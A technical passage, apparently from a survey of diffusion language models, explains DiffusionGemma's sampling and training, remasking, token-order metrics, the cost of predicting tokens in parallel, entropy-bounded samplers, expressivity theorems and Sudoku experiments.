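6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the stopping test succeeds or 48 passes are complete, then output the most probable token at each position.
7. Run the finished canvas through the network once with causal attention, add its keys and values to the cache, and start a new canvas unless the model has ended its turn.

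Step 4 is called self-conditioning. Fresh random tokens contain no information about what the network just predicted at those positions, so the system passes that information on separately. For each position, it multiplies the embedding of every vocabulary token by the token's predicted probability and adds the results. If the network gives "bank" 0.6 and "deck" 0.4, the sum is 0.6 times the vector for "bank" plus 0.4 times the vector for "deck". A small additional network then processes the sum. The masked sampler described earlier discarded a provisional "deck" between steps, but here it still contributes to a vector. The intermediate state therefore consists of the canvas and these vectors. The technical report presents self-conditioning as one way to address the independent draws within a step, which can produce a "New Angeles".

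In step 5, the temperature falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4, so early draws vary more than late ones. The sampler redraws all 256 positions on each pass without locking any tokens, so an accepted token remains only if the network stays confident at that position and the new draw repeats it.

The stopping test requires the entropy averaged over the canvas to be 0.005 or below and the most probable token at every position to be the same as in the previous pass. In the developers' evaluations, generation averaged about 12 steps per canvas. Code usually needed fewer steps than ordinary prose, and hard programming problems needed more than easy ones.

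Step 7 costs one extra pass between canvases. If a model generates N tokens on K canvases with S denoising steps in total, then

$$\text{tokens per forward pass} = \frac{N}{S + K - 1}$$

A 700-token answer generated on three canvases, at 12 steps each, averages 700 / (36 + 2), or about 18 tokens per forward pass. The causal attention in step 7 turns each finished canvas into the kind of context that an autoregressive model reads, so it serves as earlier text for the next canvas.

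### How DiffusionGemma learned to denoise

The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning. For each canvas of example text, the program draws a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a random one with probability t. The network receives the prompt and all earlier canvases uncorrupted and is trained to predict the original tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over all 256 positions, including those left unchanged. Unlike a masked model, DiffusionGemma is therefore trained throughout to judge visible tokens, since any token in its canvas may be wrong.

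The model could not denoise text at all before this stage, but it soon did well on direct answers. Long reasoning took much more training because early versions tended to repeat words or loop through the same reasoning.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote well only with many steps. When limited to 48, it often began reasoning sensibly and then got stuck repeating the same tokens. Repetition is easy to predict, so the entropy collapsed and the stopping test ended generation early. The second stage addresses this by combining reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher score, with distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the results of a slower process. The model generates answers using many steps, and is then trained with a single objective to raise the score of those answers and reach them in fewer steps.

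This stage raised the average score on a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of programming problems by 10 points. It also increased the output from 5 tokens per forward pass to nearly 20 and made answers about half as long. The objective works partly by lowering the model's entropy, so the finished model is confident early and gains little from more than 48 steps. This makes generation fast but leaves fewer opportunities to revise earlier choices.

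The final weights can still generate text autoregressively. In that mode, the model's scores fall between those of its diffusion mode and those of the original Gemma 4.

### Remasking in masked models

Plain masked diffusion never revises a kept token. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, call this the "failure to remask" property and propose a sampler, ReMDM, that removes it. At each step, every filled position becomes a mask again with probability σ. To compensate, the sampler fills more of the masked positions than it otherwise would. If α is the share of filled positions now and α′ the share due after the step, it fills each mask with probability

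$$\frac{\alpha' - (1-\sigma)\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If a 100-token text is half written and should have 60 written tokens after the next step, the ordinary sampler (σ = 0) fills 10 of the 50 masks on average. With σ = 0.2, the new sampler turns 10 of the 50 written tokens back into masks and fills 20, which also leaves 60 written. At each noise level, the network still receives the same share of masks as in training, so Wang and colleagues could use the sampler with models that others had already trained.

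They tried several ways of choosing σ. One remasks tokens more often if the network gave them a low probability when it filled them in. Another, called the loop, first writes a rough version without remasking, then repeatedly masks and refills a share of the text at a constant noise level, and finally fills what remains. They generated 5,000 web-style texts with Sahoo and colleagues' masked model and measured how closely these matched real texts in quality and variety. With more steps, ReMDM came close to an autoregressive model of the same architecture, and with few steps it lost less quality than other samplers.

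The models in that test were small, and the results for larger ones are less encouraging. *MDPO* (2025) replaces LLaDA's confidence ranking with one that can also remask earlier tokens, and reports consistent gains. By contrast, *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested three later remasking rules on two models and found that their effect depended heavily on the setting. At least one of these rules also made the output less varied. The paper attributes the limitation to the model rather than the rule. Masked training may strongly bias models towards turning masks into tokens and never the reverse. If so, effective revision needs either retraining or uniform noise.

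Researchers disagree about how to choose which tokens to remask. Zhai and colleagues' CoRe (2026) hides parts of the surrounding text to find "context-brittle" tokens, whose predictions are sensitive to the change. A token that fits only because of one doubtful neighbour would fail this test. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) argues against the approach because a prediction from partly hidden text cannot contain more information than one from the full text. That is true of an ideal predictor, but a real network's probabilities are only estimates, so testing their stability could still expose a wrong token that the network rates as likely.

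A learned rule may do better than a fixed one. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) left LLaDA's weights unchanged and trained a separate policy of about 0.3 million parameters to decide which tokens to fill, keep or remask. They rewarded the policy only for correct final answers. It scored highest among the policies they compared, with budgets of 4 to 32 forward passes on mathematics and 8 to 16 on code. This shows that remasking can help when few passes are available, but not that a masked model can correct itself as well as one trained to do so.

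### How often accepted tokens change

Uniform diffusion lets a model change any token, but DiffusionGemma rarely changes tokens the sampler has already accepted. In *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) compared the token first accepted at each position with the one in the finished block, using the 164 programming problems of the benchmark HumanEval+. In DiffusionGemma, 633 of 237,496 tokens differed (0.27%), or about four per problem. In LLaDA 2.1 mini, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of masks and random tokens, 1,441 of 51,520 differed (2.80%).

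These counts leave out positions that went back to noise and then received the same token again. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) counts every return to noise in 600 DiffusionGemma generations and reports 4,524, an average of 7.5 per generation. The median was 2, and 220 generations had none. The paper describes the model as masked and these positions as masked again, but the technical report makes clear that the sampler inserts random tokens. Both studies suggest that the model sometimes withdraws an accepted token but leaves most of them unchanged.

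One reason is that acceptance comes late. Asaria and colleagues found that the average entropy at the moment of acceptance was between 0.002 and 0.012 nats, so the network was giving nearly all the probability to one token. Until then, the provisional prediction at a position can change on every pass. Most of the model's revisions happen during this period, and Mann's count does not include them.

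Mann and colleagues also measured how often models revise tokens drafted from unfinished context. Their method, B3, starts the next block before the current one is finished, so the new block's early tokens depend on text that may still change. DiffusionGemma later edited 1.98% of these tokens and LLaDA 2.1 mini edited 4.29%. These rates are higher than in normal generation, but both models still kept at least 95% of the drafted tokens. B3 doesn't make generation more global, because the next block never affects the current one. It saves time at the end of a block, where few tokens are left to accept. In DiffusionGemma, the last fifth of a block took 22% of the steps and produced 10% of the tokens.

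### Measuring parallelism and order

Two numbers describe how a model fills a block. Zhong and colleagues measure parallelism as the number of tokens divided by the number of steps in which at least one token became final. An autoregressive model scores 1. For order they use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions. A pair is concordant if the left token became final first and discordant if the right one did. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n tokens,

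$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Strict left-to-right generation gives 1, and strict right-to-left generation gives −1.

The masked sampler that generated "She fished from the bank of the river" filled positions 1 and 2 first, then 4 and 7, then 6 and 8, and finally 3 and 5. It produced eight tokens in four steps, so its parallelism is 2. Of the 28 token pairs, 16 are concordant, 8 are discordant and 4 are tied, so τ = 8/28, or 0.29. Ties lower τ even when no token is out of order, so filling the positions strictly from left to right, two at a time, would give τ = 24/28, or 0.86. For a block of 32 tokens filled four per step, the maximum τ is 0.90.

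Zhong and colleagues ran LLaDA2-flash, a block diffusion model with 100 billion parameters, on 58 benchmarks. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code, which is close to left-to-right generation given the effect of ties. It was lower for tasks that involve using tools or understanding a passage.

Parallelism was highest in code and tool use, and the tokens finalized together were mostly predictable, such as line breaks, brackets and stock phrases. Correct answers showed more parallelism than incorrect ones. That does not mean parallel writing improves accuracy, since a model will be both more confident and more often right on a problem that is easy for it.

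The left-to-right pattern had two notable exceptions. In the last block of an answer, τ dropped in every type of task, which Zhong and colleagues explain as the model placing the end token first and then filling in the text before it. In answers that fell into repetition and ran on to the 32,000-token limit, τ was close to zero and parallelism was five to seven times its normal level. Once a loop starts, every next token is easy to predict, so the sampler accepts many of them at once. Tokens that become final in the same step are ties, so the low τ doesn't show that the model was writing in an unusual order.

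Zhong and colleagues also averaged the step at which each part of speech appeared, using answers to knowledge questions:

| Part of speech | Average step |
|---|---|
| Interjections | 2.3 |
| Numbers | 3.3 |
| Proper nouns | 3.6 |
| Punctuation | 4.6 |
| Nouns | 4.8 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 5.3 |
| Verbs | 5.6 |
| Prepositions | 6.1 |
| Adjectives | 6.3 |

They conclude that the model builds a structural backbone first and adds detail later. The figures support this only loosely. Verbs come later than expected for a backbone, and determiners and prepositions come after nouns, the opposite of a sampler that fixes small grammatical words first. All the averages lie within four steps of each other. The table's caption also defines the step as the token's position inside the block, although averages this low fit steps better than positions. Steps and positions rise together in a model that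 writes mostly from left to right, so a word type that tends to open a block would have a low average whatever the model's strategy.

### Order in DiffusionGemma and the pull of the leftmost gap

DiffusionGemma's larger canvas leaves more room to generate tokens out of left-to-right order, and its sampler does so to some extent. Asaria and colleagues measured this with τ_b, a version of Kendall's τ that partly corrects for ties, leaving out end tokens and padding. Values ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests. On most of these tasks, the model accepted between 13 and 26 tokens at a time. For structured data in the JSON format, τ_b was −0.04, so position had almost no bearing on order. The request already determines many of the brackets and field names in JSON, so the model can fill them in before the text to their left.

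The canvas fills roughly from left to right, with a good deal of disorder at short range. When Asaria's team grouped tokens into bins and compared the bins, τ_b on mathematics rose from 0.59 for bins of 4 tokens to 0.91 for bins of 64.

Mann and colleagues reported higher τ_b values for the same model, with medians of 0.76 on HumanEval+ and 0.84 on science questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.90 for LLaDA 2.1 mini. They took the median over blocks and left out the last block of each answer, where order tends to break down. Asaria's team used only 20 prompts per task type, averaged over whole answers and included the last canvas. These choices may explain much of the difference, so a model's τ_b is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

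Diffusion models can start anywhere in a sequence, but they tend to generate from left to right. To explain this, Mann and colleagues point to Sumi, a uniform diffusion model trained from scratch without blocks. Sumi showed this tendency on three of four tasks with a confidence-based sampler, but not with a sampler that follows the random process in the theory. The order therefore seems to come from the sampler's preference for confident tokens, but this doesn't explain what determines where a model is confident.

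Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, measured how far ahead four masked models could make confident predictions: LLaDA, Fast-dLLM v2 and two sizes of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. They had each model write from left to right, one token at a time, and recorded how far each position was from the leftmost mask when the model's top prediction there first passed a probability of 0.9. For 15 to 24% of positions, the prediction passed this threshold only once the position was itself the leftmost mask. For 60 to 64%, it did so within seven positions of the leftmost mask. Almost no predictions passed the threshold more than 16 positions away. Although these models can attend in both directions, they still mostly need the words just before a position to predict its token confidently.

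For this reason, a wide window adds little speed to these models. Makarov and colleagues compared a sampler that accepts any confident token in the window with one that accepts only an unbroken run starting at the leftmost mask. The second sampler produced at least 92% as many tokens per forward pass in all 34 settings. It was also 3 to 46 points more accurate on school mathematics, depending on the model and window.

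The largest losses came from end tokens. When no position passes the threshold, the usual sampler accepts the most confident one anywhere in the window. This is often an end token far to the right, so the rest of the answer has to fit before it. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 77.7% with blocks of 32 tokens to 13.2% with a single block of 256, a drop similar to the one its developers had seen. Allowing end tokens only at the leftmost mask raised accuracy to 64.5%, and accepting all tokens from the left raised it to 79.3%.

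This seems to contradict Hou and Kwok, who found that strict left-to-right order was the worst option for LLaDA. But they tested programming problems with blocks of 32 tokens, and a misplaced end token can do less damage in a block that short. Free order may therefore be harmless or even useful over a sentence but harmful over a page, at least for models that never revise a token once it is placed. None of Makarov's four models can revise, so the result does not carry over directly to DiffusionGemma, which was trained on random noise and can withdraw a token that conflicts with later context.

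## What parallel prediction costs and what free order gains

When a diffusion model fills several positions in one step, it predicts each token independently of the others filled in that step, so the tokens may not fit together. But it can also fill the easy positions first and leave the hard ones until the text around them is in place. A simple mathematical bound and several experiments establish the drawback of parallel prediction. The evidence that a free order helps consists of theorems about what such models could compute and small experiments with puzzles.

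### Why tokens filled together can clash

Let Y stand for the tokens y₁ to y_k that a model fills in one step, and X for everything the network reads in that step. The network outputs a separate set of probabilities for each position, and the sampler draws from each set independently. It therefore treats the probability of the whole group as a product:

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_\theta(y_i \mid X)$$

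The product is exact only if the tokens are independent given X. In Dieleman's "New Angeles" example, they are not. Suppose a sentence needs a two-token city name, and the training text has "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A perfect network gives "New" and "Los" probability 1/2 each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 1/2 each at the second.

| Text | Probability in the data | Probability when one step fills both positions |
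|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the samples mix the two cities, although every probability the network gave was correct for its own position. The error comes entirely from drawing the positions independently.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, use a lower bound on this error, which Huang and colleagues proved in 2022 for text generated in a single step:

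$$\min_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{data}}(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P_\theta(Y \mid X)\bigr) \;\ge\; C(Y \mid X) = \sum_i H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The left side is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data that any such model can reach. H is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all outcomes, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two. C, the conditional total correlation, measures how strongly the tokens depend on one another. In the example, the two positions have an entropy of 1 bit each. The pair has two equally likely outcomes, so its entropy is also 1 bit, and C = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The probabilities in the table give the same result, since each real city is twice as likely in the data as in the model, which makes the divergence log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

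Filling one position first removes the error but requires a second forward pass. If the sampler draws "New" and runs the network again with "New" in X, the network gives "York" a probability of 1. Each step fills a single token, so C is zero both times.

Kang and colleagues extend the bound to any number of steps T. If S_i is the group of tokens that step i fills, and S_{<i} is everything filled earlier, the bound becomes

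$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,C(S_i \mid X, S_{<i})\,\bigr]$$

With the best possible grouping, the sum never rises as steps are added, and it reaches zero when each step fills one token. These limits apply to a perfect network. Zhong and colleagues show that a real network's error in each step is C plus its own errors at the individual positions.

Always taking the most probable token does not solve the problem. Suppose "New York" has a probability of 0.4, and "Los Angeles" and "Los Alamos" have 0.3 each. The most probable first token is "Los", at 0.6, and the most probable second token is "York", at 0.4, so the model writes "Los York".

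### How the cost depends on the task

Nobody can compute C exactly for real text, so Kang and colleagues studied four operations on a list of n items for which the formula gives an exact answer.

Copying the list has C = 0, because the input fixes every output token. Replacing the item at a stated position also has C = 0. Replacing one item chosen at random looks just as easy, but exactly one position must change, so each position depends on all the others. Here C is 1 bit for a list of two and approaches 1.44 bits as the list grows. Shuffling the list is much worse, because an item placed in one position cannot appear in another:

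$$C = n\log_2 n - \log_2 n!$$

For two items this is 1 bit, as with the two cities. For five items it is 4.7 bits, and it grows without limit as the list gets longer. A perfect model that shuffles five items in one step produces a valid result only 3.8% of the time (5!/5⁵). Filling two positions per step is more reliable, but still succeeds only 25% of the time on a list of ten, while filling one position per step always succeeds.

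Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on these tasks. Its accuracy matched the predictions, and for shuffling it fell towards zero as the list grew whenever the model filled more than one token per step. They also built a benchmark of realistic tasks that are trivial for people and autoregressive models, and found that diffusion models did far worse on it when generating in parallel. They argue that the usual mathematics and coding tests can hide this problem.

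Much ordinary output is like copying, in that the existing text largely determines it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a `for` loop, whose first line determines the line break and indentation that follow. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* includes a data-extraction task and a code-correction task where the prompt largely determines the output, and the model finished each in two or three steps.

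The list tasks also reveal a weakness in samplers that accept every token above a confidence threshold. When the task is to replace one random item in a list of ten, a perfect network gives the original item a probability of 0.9 at each position. With a threshold of 0.8, the sampler accepts all ten original items at once and returns the list unchanged, which is always wrong even though each token is likely to be right by itself. When the task is to shuffle the list, no token has a probability above 0.5 until one item remains, so a threshold above 0.5 makes the sampler fall back on one token per step, and it always succeeds. A high threshold prevents errors on both tasks but gives up most of the speed.

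### Smaller blocks and single tokens

The most direct remedy is to fill in fewer tokens at a time. Zhong and colleagues observe that the diffusion models that come closest to autoregressive models in accuracy usually generate text in short blocks. They also ran the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2-flash with three block lengths, using a sampler that accepts every token above a confidence threshold.

| Benchmark | Blocks of 32 | Blocks of 64 | Blocks of 128 |
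|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.1% | 62.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5% | 91.5% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 61.7% | 59.2% |

Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing dependence among tokens in longer blocks. That can only be part of the explanation, because C depends on how many tokens a step accepts together. A sampler that accepts one token per step has no dependence error, however long the block is. A longer block also gives the sampler more room to place an end token too early, a fault that Makarov and colleagues found in other masked models. That would fit the table, where the decline is far larger on the easy GSM8K problems than on the hard AIME ones.

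The most cautious setting in the study was for openPangu-7B-Diffusion, a model designed for Huawei chips. With blocks of four and one token accepted per pass, it scored 67.7% on HumanEval, against 18.9% with blocks of 32 and an acceptance threshold. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the cautious setting did worse, at 36% against 48%. The two settings differ in both block length and acceptance rule, and the results point in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence about dependence between tokens.

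### Accepting tokens by entropy

A better sampler would fill many positions when the tokens are nearly independent and few when they are not. It can't measure C, because the network gives no joint probabilities, but it can compute an upper limit. The entropy of a group is at least as large as the entropy of any single member. Replacing H(Y | X) in the formula for C with the largest single entropy therefore gives a number that C cannot exceed:

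$$C(Y \mid X) \;\le\; \sum_i H(y_i \mid X) - \max_i H(y_i \mid X)$$

*Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues, 2025) turns this inequality into a sampler. At each step, the sampler ranks the masked positions, for example from most to least certain, and accepts as many as it can while the right-hand side stays within a fixed budget. A budget of zero gives essentially one token per step, and an unlimited budget fills everything at once. Without retraining, the method made generation two to three times as fast on LLaDA and on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked model, with no loss of accuracy on standard coding and mathematics tests.

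DiffusionGemma uses this rule with a budget of 0.1 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is computed with natural logarithms, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats. The sampler sorts the 256 positions by entropy, lowest first, and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the entropies of the first k − 1 positions add up to at most 0.1 nats. The k-th position has the largest entropy in the group, so leaving it out of the sum is the same as subtracting the maximum from the group's total.

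In the two-city example, both positions have an entropy of 0.69 nats. For k = 1 there is nothing to add up, so the sampler can always accept one token. For k = 2 the sum is 0.69, far over the budget. The sampler therefore accepts one token, say "New", and puts a random token in the other position. On the next pass, "New" is in the network's input. A random draw would produce that word only about once in 262,000 times, so it is unlikely to be noise, and a good network predicts "York" with near certainty. Both entropies are now close to zero, so the sampler accepts both tokens and the text is "New York".

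The rule can be too cautious. If a user asks for the results of ten coin tosses, the tokens are independent and C is zero, so one step could fill them all. But each result has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the rule accepts only one per pass. The rule uses only the uncertainty at each position, and uncertain tokens can be independent.

The rule can also be too lenient in DiffusionGemma, because the sampler computes entropy after dividing the network's scores by the temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4. In the list of ten, each position keeps its item with probability 0.9. At a temperature of 0.8, the entropy per position is 0.23 nats and the rule accepts one token. At 0.4, the probability rises to 0.996 and the entropy drops to 0.027 nats, so the rule accepts four, even though the tokens depend on each other just as much as before. Ben-Hamu and colleagues' proof also assumes that the sampler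 fills each position once, whereas DiffusionGemma redraws all of them on every pass. The budget is therefore a practical setting for DiffusionGemma and does not guarantee a limit on the error.

### Editing the draft afterwards

Zhong and colleagues propose a remedy called generate-then-edit, in which the model quickly writes a draft that may contain clashing tokens, then repairs it in parallel. In their mathematical version, each round runs the network on the whole draft and redraws every position where the network's top probability passes a threshold. Tokens redrawn in the same round are still drawn independently of one another, given the previous draft. But each depends on that entire draft, so the dependencies between tokens that a single step discards can build up over several rounds.

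They prove that the process settles into a stable distribution if the tokens influence one another weakly enough. They measure the influence on a position by finding the largest change in its probabilities that a different token at each other position could cause, then adding up these changes. The proof requires this total to be below 1 for every position.

The two-city example fails this condition. Suppose the network predicts each of the two positions from the other. Changing "York" to "Angeles" then changes its prediction for the first position from "New" to "Los" with certainty, an influence of exactly 1. If the draft reads "New Angeles", the network predicts "Los" from "Angeles" and "York" from "New". The sampler changes both positions at once and writes "Los York". The next round changes both back, and the draft alternates between the two forever. Editing one position per round would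 fix the draft in one round.

The proof therefore covers weakly linked tokens and leaves out the strong links that cause the worst clashes. The distribution the sampler settles into also may not match real text. To show that it does, Zhong and colleagues must assume that the product of the separate probabilities already equals the true joint probability for every group the sampler edits, which amounts to assuming there is no dependence error.

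DiffusionGemma does something similar, since it redraws its whole canvas on every pass. Its technical report gives the example of a prompt that asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. The autoregressive Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the calculation, arrived at −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's provisional answer also began as −1, but it changed to −15 and then −25 as the reasoning developed later in the canvas, and the model finished in five denoising steps. The developers chose the example and turned off both models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. An autoregressive model could work out the answer before stating it if the reasoning came first, so the benefit applies mainly when the format puts the answer before the reasoning.

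### Training the model to be more certain

The second stage of DiffusionGemma's training changes the network so that each step has less uncertainty to resolve, whereas the remedies described so far change the sampler. This stage combines distillation with reinforcement learning. Before it, the model's scores kept rising as the step limit increased to 192. The developers describe generation at that limit as close to writing one token at a time in any order.

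The second stage trains the model to reach its own many-step answers in fewer steps, which lowers the entropy of its predictions. Lower entropy triggers the stopping test sooner, so the runs the model learns from also take fewer and fewer steps. Speed continued to improve after the scores levelled off, and output rose from 5 tokens per forward pass to nearly 20.

The two-city example shows why lower entropy helps. Suppose training shifts the model from an even split to "New York" 98% of the time. The entropy at each position falls from 0.69 to 0.098 nats, just under the budget of 0.1, so the sampler can accept both tokens in one step. Independent draws now mix the cities in about 4% of samples, down from 50%.

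The bound still holds, however. This model's divergence from the original data, in which the two cities are equally common, has grown from 1 bit to 4.7 bits because it almost never writes "Los Angeles". Training has replaced the original distribution with a narrower one that is easier to generate in parallel. This loses nothing on a mathematics problem with one right answer, but it could make stories or lists of ideas more alike. The benchmarks in the technical report mostly score correctness, so they would not measure that loss.

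### Answers that are certain but take several passes

Even when an answer doesn't depend on chance, one pass may not be enough. The technical report compares two tasks in which DiffusionGemma writes 20 binary digits. In the first, each digit depends on the two digits before it in the model's own output. In the second, the same rule applies to a string in the prompt. The model took 7 steps on the first task and 4 on the second.

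Both tasks have exactly one correct output, so C is zero in both, and a perfect predictor could write either in a single step. The difference lies in the amount of computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, and one pass through them can carry out only so many operations in sequence. In the second task, the network can work out every digit separately from the prompt. In the first, the digits form a chain, and extra passes give the network time to follow it. (The chain in this example repeats "0 1 1" throughout, so a network could also have recognised the pattern.)

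Denoising steps therefore both let tokens depend on one another and add computation. Chain of thought also adds computation for an autoregressive model, which writes out intermediate results and then uses them to reach the answer.

### What masked diffusion can compute in theory

In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) mathematically compare the expressive power of the two methods, meaning which problems a network could solve if it had the right weights. Their diffusion model has two transformers, a planner that chooses which positions to fill at each step and a predictor that chooses the tokens. The planner may reopen positions it has already filled. Svete and Sabharwal show that one network with a confidence-based sampler can replace both transformers, and that a model that never reopens a position can match one that does if it has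 more output space.

The additional power of masked diffusion comes from leaving the hard positions until the easier ones are done. Svete and Sabharwal prove that if the sampler instead picks positions at random, as the basic theory of masked diffusion assumes, then a model that predicts every position perfectly from any pattern of masks can solve only problems that a transformer can already solve in one pass. The sampler might pick the final answer first, so the network has to be able to produce it with no intermediate results.

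Their first main result is that masked diffusion can solve every problem that a transformer with chain of thought can solve, in no more steps. The diffusion model simulates the autoregressive one by filling in one position at a time, but it may need much more space. For an input of N tokens and a chain of thought of T steps, the construction uses T + (N + T)² output positions, or 40,100 when N and T are both 100. The squared term comes from simulating causal attention with bidirectional attention, and it disappears if the diffusion model uses causal attention itself. Chain of thought can also simulate diffusion, with extra steps.

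Diffusion also needs far fewer steps for some problems, including recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading. Following five cups through a long list of swaps is a problem of this type. An autoregressive model with chain of thought can write down the arrangement after each swap, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A model can instead merge all 500 pairs of neighbouring swaps at once, because combining two swaps into a single rearrangement doesn't require knowing where the cups are. Merging the results in pairs again gives 250 rearrangements, then 125, and after ten rounds only one remains. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length. Svete and Sabharwal prove that masked diffusion can recognise every regular language in that number of steps, with an output no longer than the input. Chain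 of thought cannot match this for the hardest regular languages, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different, really are different.

If masked diffusion uses the same number of steps however long the input is, it can do no more than a single transformer pass, so the number of steps has to grow with the problem. Some problems seem to be sequential by nature, such as working out the output of a logic circuit and linear programming (finding the best value of a quantity subject to linear constraints). If, as most researchers believe, such problems have no fast parallel solution, diffusion gains nothing on them. Svete and Sabharwal expect autoregressive models to be more efficient on these problems because they can reuse their key-value cache.

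The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The networks store numbers at a fixed precision, and their vectors get longer as the input does, so each input length has its own network. The vectors that encode each token's position also contain results of division that the network could not compute itself. Most importantly, the theorems assume that the planner and the predictor work perfectly. Svete and Sabharwal leave open whether training could produce such a planner, and they cite research suggesting that transformers have difficulty learning the arithmetic it would need. The paper contains no experiments.

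The step count also doesn't include the extra arithmetic in each diffusion pass. The method for the cups needs hundreds of open positions at once, more than the 256 on DiffusionGemma's canvas, so a block diffusion model would have to spread the work over several blocks in sequence and would lose part of the advantage.

### Sudoku and planning puzzles

Puzzles provided an early practical argument for free order. In 2024 Ye, Gao and colleagues published *Beyond Autoregression*, on discrete diffusion for reasoning and planning. According to Kang and colleagues, the paper showed that diffusion models outperformed autoregressive ones on tasks such as Sudoku and Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

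A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. One of the puzzles that Zhong and colleagues used begins with this row, where dots mark the blanks:

`. . . 2 3 4 5 9 7`

The missing digits are 1, 6 and 8. The third column already contains 1 and 6, so the third cell must be 8. The second column contains a 6, so with the 8 placed, the second cell must be 1, which leaves 6 for the first cell. The easiest order is right to left. A model that writes from left to right without notes has to produce the 6 first, when a direct check of the row, column and box still allows both 6 and 8. It would have to do the rest of the reasoning in a single forward pass.

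Zhong and colleagues generated 150 such puzzles. They fine-tuned Dream and Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model of similar size, on 50 of them and tested on the other 100. The table shows the percentage solved after different numbers of passes through the training puzzles, with a dash where the paper gives no result.

| Passes through the training data | Dream (diffusion) | Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) |
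|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | – |
| 10 | 80 | 15 |
| 20 | – | 17 |
| 50 | – | 55 |

The diffusion model learned much faster, but the autoregressive model was still improving when its results ended, so the table does not show which would end up better. The two models also started from different weights and used different training software, so they differ in more than generation order. An autoregressive model could do fairly well without fine-tuning. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 63 puzzles without it, while LLaDA2-flash, also not fine-tuned, solved 78.

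The instructions also favoured diffusion because they required the models to output the finished grid with no reasoning. An autoregressive model can use chain of thought to get around its fixed order, working out the cells in any sequence before copying out the grid. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what free order adds when neither kind of model can reason in writing first, but it does not show which kind solves Sudoku better in normal use.

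Zhong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models spontaneously fill the easy cells first and use them to work out the rest. This is plausible, since a sampler that ranks positions by confidence should start with cells like the 8 above. But for Sudoku they report only accuracy, not the order in which the models filled the cells.

They found a similar pattern on grids of interlocking sums, in which six equations must hold at once. After five passes through 50 training puzzles, LLaDA solved 42% and Dream 40%, while Qwen3-8B solved none. After ten passes, Qwen3-8B reached 25%. Before any fine-tuning, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 26%, and the best diffusion model, which is much smaller, solved 16%.

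In a larger Sudoku experiment, DiffusionGemma's developers trained the model on a public set of puzzles using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, here totaling about 8 million parameters. On 4,096 new puzzles, accuracy rose from 0% to 84.4%, and the average number of denoising steps fell from about 41 to 11. Fine-tuning all the weights brought accuracy above 85%.

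The starting score of 0% exaggerates the improvement in reasoning. In the technical report's example, the original model ignored the instruction to output only the grid, attempted a faulty solution in its reasoning section and never gave a final answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the answer format.

The developers report no autoregressive model fine-tuned in the same way. They could have used Gemma 4, which DiffusionGemma started from, or DiffusionGemma itself, which can still write from left to right and was trained on Sudoku with a next-token loss alongside the denoising loss. Running the fine-tuned model in both modes would have compared the two ways of generating with the same weights and training data. Without such a test, the experiment shows that a diffusion model can learn to solve most Sudoku puzzles in about 11 passes, but not how much of that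 success comes from free order.

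## Fixing parts of the text and enforcing rules on it

The simplest way to intervene in diffusion sampling is to start from a sequence that already contains some of the final tokens. The network then fills in the rest around them. Enforcing a rule on the whole text, such as requiring valid JSON, is harder because the system has to check a text that still has gaps.

### Writing tokens into the sequence

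Suppose a user wants a particular passage, the anchor, to appear in the output with L_f tokens before it and L_b tokens after it. With m for a mask, the starting sequence is

$$y^{(0)} = (\text{prompt},\ \underbrace{m,\ldots,m}_{L_f},\ \text{anchor},\ \underbrace{m,\ldots,m}_{L_b})$$

The sampler runs as usual but never changes the anchor, which is the text the user has fixed in place. An anchor with no masks after it fixes the ending, and several anchors together form a template. *Thinking Inside the Mask* (2025) calls this approach in-place prompting.

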